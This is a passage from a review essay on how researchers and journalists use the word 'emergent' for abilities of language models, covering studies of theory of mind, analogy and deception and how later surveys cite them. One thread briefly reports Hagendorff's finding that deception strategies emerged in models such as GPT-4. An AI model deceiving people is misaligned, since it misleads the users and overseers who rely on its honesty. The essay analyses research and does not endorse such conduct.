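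### Two titles that kept the word

Webb and colleagues posted "Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models" as a preprint in December 2022 and published it under the same title in Nature Human Behaviour the following July. The main claim also stayed the same, but other wording became more careful. The preprint's abstract described the digit problems as "closely modeled on" Raven's matrices, while the journal's abstract described them as a non-visual task based on the same rule structure.

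Webb and colleagues make that claim more firmly in the abstract than in the introduction. In the abstract, they write that models such as GPT-3 "have acquired an emergent ability", but in the introduction they write that the most sophisticated models "may already possess an emergent capacity to reason by analogy". They explain emerging "zero-shot" as emerging without direct training, so the later dispute over whether the problems were new to GPT-3 was also about whether the word "emergent" fits.

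Hagendorff's title also stayed the same from the July 2023 preprint to PNAS. In the PNAS abstract, he still writes that deception strategies "emerged in state-of-the-art LLMs". He used the word often at the time, and the preprint cites two more of his 2023 papers with "emergent" or "emerged" in the title. One of them, a study of reasoning errors with Fabi and Kosinski, originally had a title ending "but disappeared in ChatGPT". There, "emerged" clearly refers to how successive models behaved rather than to a permanent gain from scale, since the errors disappeared in the next model.

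### Press coverage and expert reactions

Less than two weeks after Kosinski posted the first version, Discover Magazine covered it under the headline *AI Chatbot Spontaneously Develops A Theory of Mind* (2023), which dropped his "may have". According to the article, theory of mind seemed to have been absent "until last year when it spontaneously emerged", which makes an unplanned ability sound like a sudden event with a date. The article also reported Kosinski's alternative explanation, that the model might be exploiting unknown patterns in language.

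By May, the magazine's coverage had become more sceptical. In *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?*, Cottier (2023) called Kosinski's conclusion a "stunning claim" and reported that small changes to the stories confused even the strongest models. Tomer Ullman, whose altered stories had prompted Kosinski to add controls, told the magazine that the result would be a watershed "if it were true".

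Melanie Mitchell, a complexity researcher who co-wrote "Large Language Models and Emergence", objected to a different part of the title. In a comment quoted in HOLO's *Do Large Language Models Display Emergent Theory of Mind?*, she said the results fitted earlier evidence that such models can follow the facts about people and things in a short, simple story. She considered it "vast over-interpretation" to describe that skill as theory of mind. Her objection applies whether the scores rose suddenly or smoothly. Sahin and colleagues' later finding about false beliefs and Python lists fits her description of the skill well.

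In a comment for journalists on the analogy paper, published in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at GPT-3 large language model* (2023), Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey shifted from one meaning of "emergent" to another. He first described the whole as "greater than the sum of the parts", which suggests a new level of organisation. He then explained emergence as solving problems that a system "wasn't specifically designed to do", the by-product meaning. Finally, he warned that if emergence was becoming evident, developers should be cautious about "building bigger AIs". But Webb and colleagues had not tested whether bigger models were better at analogy, so their study gave no particular reason to worry about size.

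Kosinski kept talking about emergence after removing the word from his title. In an interview with Dolan (2025), *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability*, he called theory of mind "one of many emergent abilities observed in modern AI systems". He also spoke of the "rapid emergence of human-like abilities", although his study had described the improvement as gradual. Both descriptions can be true, because several gradual improvements can follow each other quickly, but a reader of the interview would probably imagine a jump.

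### How later papers cite the results

Some later papers turn the results into claims about model size. *Making sense of transformer success*, published in April 2025, derives a cutoff of 100 billion parameters from Kosinski's study. The figure is just a round number in the gap between the model sizes Kosinski tested. BLOOM is above the cutoff, with 176 billion parameters, but solved none of his tasks.

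A few lines earlier, *Making sense of transformer success* gives Kosinski's actual claim, that the ability emerges while a network learns to process language. The article also calls the conclusion "far from definitive". It matches GPT-4 to seven-year-old children, as Kosinski did in August 2023, but the PNAS version had lowered the age to six about five months before the article appeared.

The problem is worse in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the use of language models to assess people's personality and mental health. It presents the "spontaneous emergence" of theory of mind as part of the theoretical basis for such assessments. It also calls the ability a "byproduct of scaling", whereas Kosinski wrote of improving language skills.

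Li and colleagues repeat the February 2023 result that davinci-003 scored 93%, the level of a nine-year-old. They add that GPT-4 reached the level of six- to seven-year-olds under stricter conditions. Their summary table leaves out the stricter conditions, so GPT-4 appears to have a less mature theory of mind than the older davinci-003. Under those stricter conditions, davinci-003 did worse than three-year-olds.

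The reference list helps explain the mistake. It contains Kosinski's preprint twice, under the old title and the new one, so two versions of one study look like two studies. The survey also describes the 93% as "accuracy", but it was the share of tasks on which the model answered all six questions correctly. If errors were independent, davinci-003 would have answered nearly 99% of the individual questions correctly. The same table lists Claude and Guanaco as performing at adult level and cites Street and colleagues, but their abstract reports that result for GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM. Li and colleagues warn that standard tests may overstate how robust the models' social reasoning is, but that warning doesn't correct the figures.

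Old versions are easy to cite by accident. In July 2026, Stanford's business school still displayed the March 2023 abstract of Kosinski's paper, with the original title and a score of 90% for davinci-003. The suggested citation on IDEAS, an index of economics papers, still uses that title. A researcher who relies on either page has no obvious reason to suspect that the same model later scored 20%.

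Hagendorff's results have also become a little simpler in citation. Davinci-003's answers leaned towards deception, but Keller and Eisenmann write that it failed to deceive even in simple scenarios and call the difference from GPT-4 a "leap". They say the cause could be size, memorised data or training methods. Shkolnikov's objection concerns another possible meaning of "emerged", that a deceptive objective originated inside the model.

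The better wording did not prevent every misreading, since Pang and colleagues were responding to the version with the neutral title when they wrote to PNAS about a "sudden jump". Their letter's ten references do not include Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 paper.

### Why use the word at all?

One explanation is that "emerged" attracts attention, and the 2023 coverage gives this some support, though "theory of mind" and "spontaneously" seem to have attracted more. Discover's first headline kept both and replaced "emerged" with "develops". The PNAS version had neither "spontaneously" nor "emerged" in its title, and Dolan's headline still referred to an "uncanny human-like ability". Nobody seems to have counted how often papers in this field use "emergent", or compared the attention that papers receive with and without it. Readers also can't tell from a title why its author chose it.

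The other explanation is that psychologists and neural-network researchers already used "emerge" for abilities that nobody trained directly. In the first version of his paper, Kosinski cited image-recognition networks that had learned to count or had become susceptible to human-like optical illusions. He also wrote that theory of mind in humans probably "emerged as a byproduct of increasing language ability", which does not imply that children acquire it suddenly. Webb and colleagues similarly ask whether human cognitive capacities "might emerge" in a generic network given enough training data.

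This older use of the word is legitimate and fits what the three studies mainly claim. But by 2023, leaving the word undefined in a paper about language models risked confusion, because Wei and colleagues' definition, which ties it to scale, was already well known. An author could easily avoid this by writing "without direct training" or "in newer models", depending on which they meant.

### Usage in journals since then

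The word "emergent" has lasted longest in research on analogy. Webb and colleagues kept "emergent analogical reasoning" in the title of their 2025 reply in PNAS Nexus, and De Varda and colleagues repeated the phrase in the title of their replication. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024) suggests that analogy "might emerge from domain general processes", which uses the older meaning. Recent titles on theory of mind tend to be plainer. Strachan and colleagues used the word "testing" in theirs, and Street and colleagues stated the level of performance they found.

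Neither PNAS nor Nature Human Behaviour appears to have published guidance on when authors may call an ability emergent. Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for Strachan and colleagues' paper gives some idea of how reviewers handle such claims. One reviewer mentions the "speculation" that followed Kosinski's preprint and welcomes a more systematic study. The reviewer also asks for an open model such as LLaMA 2, which others could use to repeat the work, because ChatGPT was closed and kept changing.

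A second reviewer complained of "frequent anthropomorphization" and wanted a broader comparison to separate the effects of size, training and human feedback. The third found the abstract "surprisingly lukewarm" and thought it should state that the experiments "conclusively demonstrate theory of mind capabilities at human level". The editors prioritized altered stories and an open model. They did not single out the comparison by size, and the results for the smaller LLaMA 2 models went into the supplement.

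In a more recent PNAS exchange over other human terms, Steven Lehr and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-4o's answers resembled cognitive dissonance, the tension people feel when their actions conflict with their attitudes. They described the result as an analog of "humanlike cognitive selfhood". Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) replied in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that the effect could simply come from earlier text in the prompt shaping what the model writes next. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) rejected the charge of anthropomorphism, saying they had claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient. But they called the effect "alarmingly humanlike" in the reply's title.
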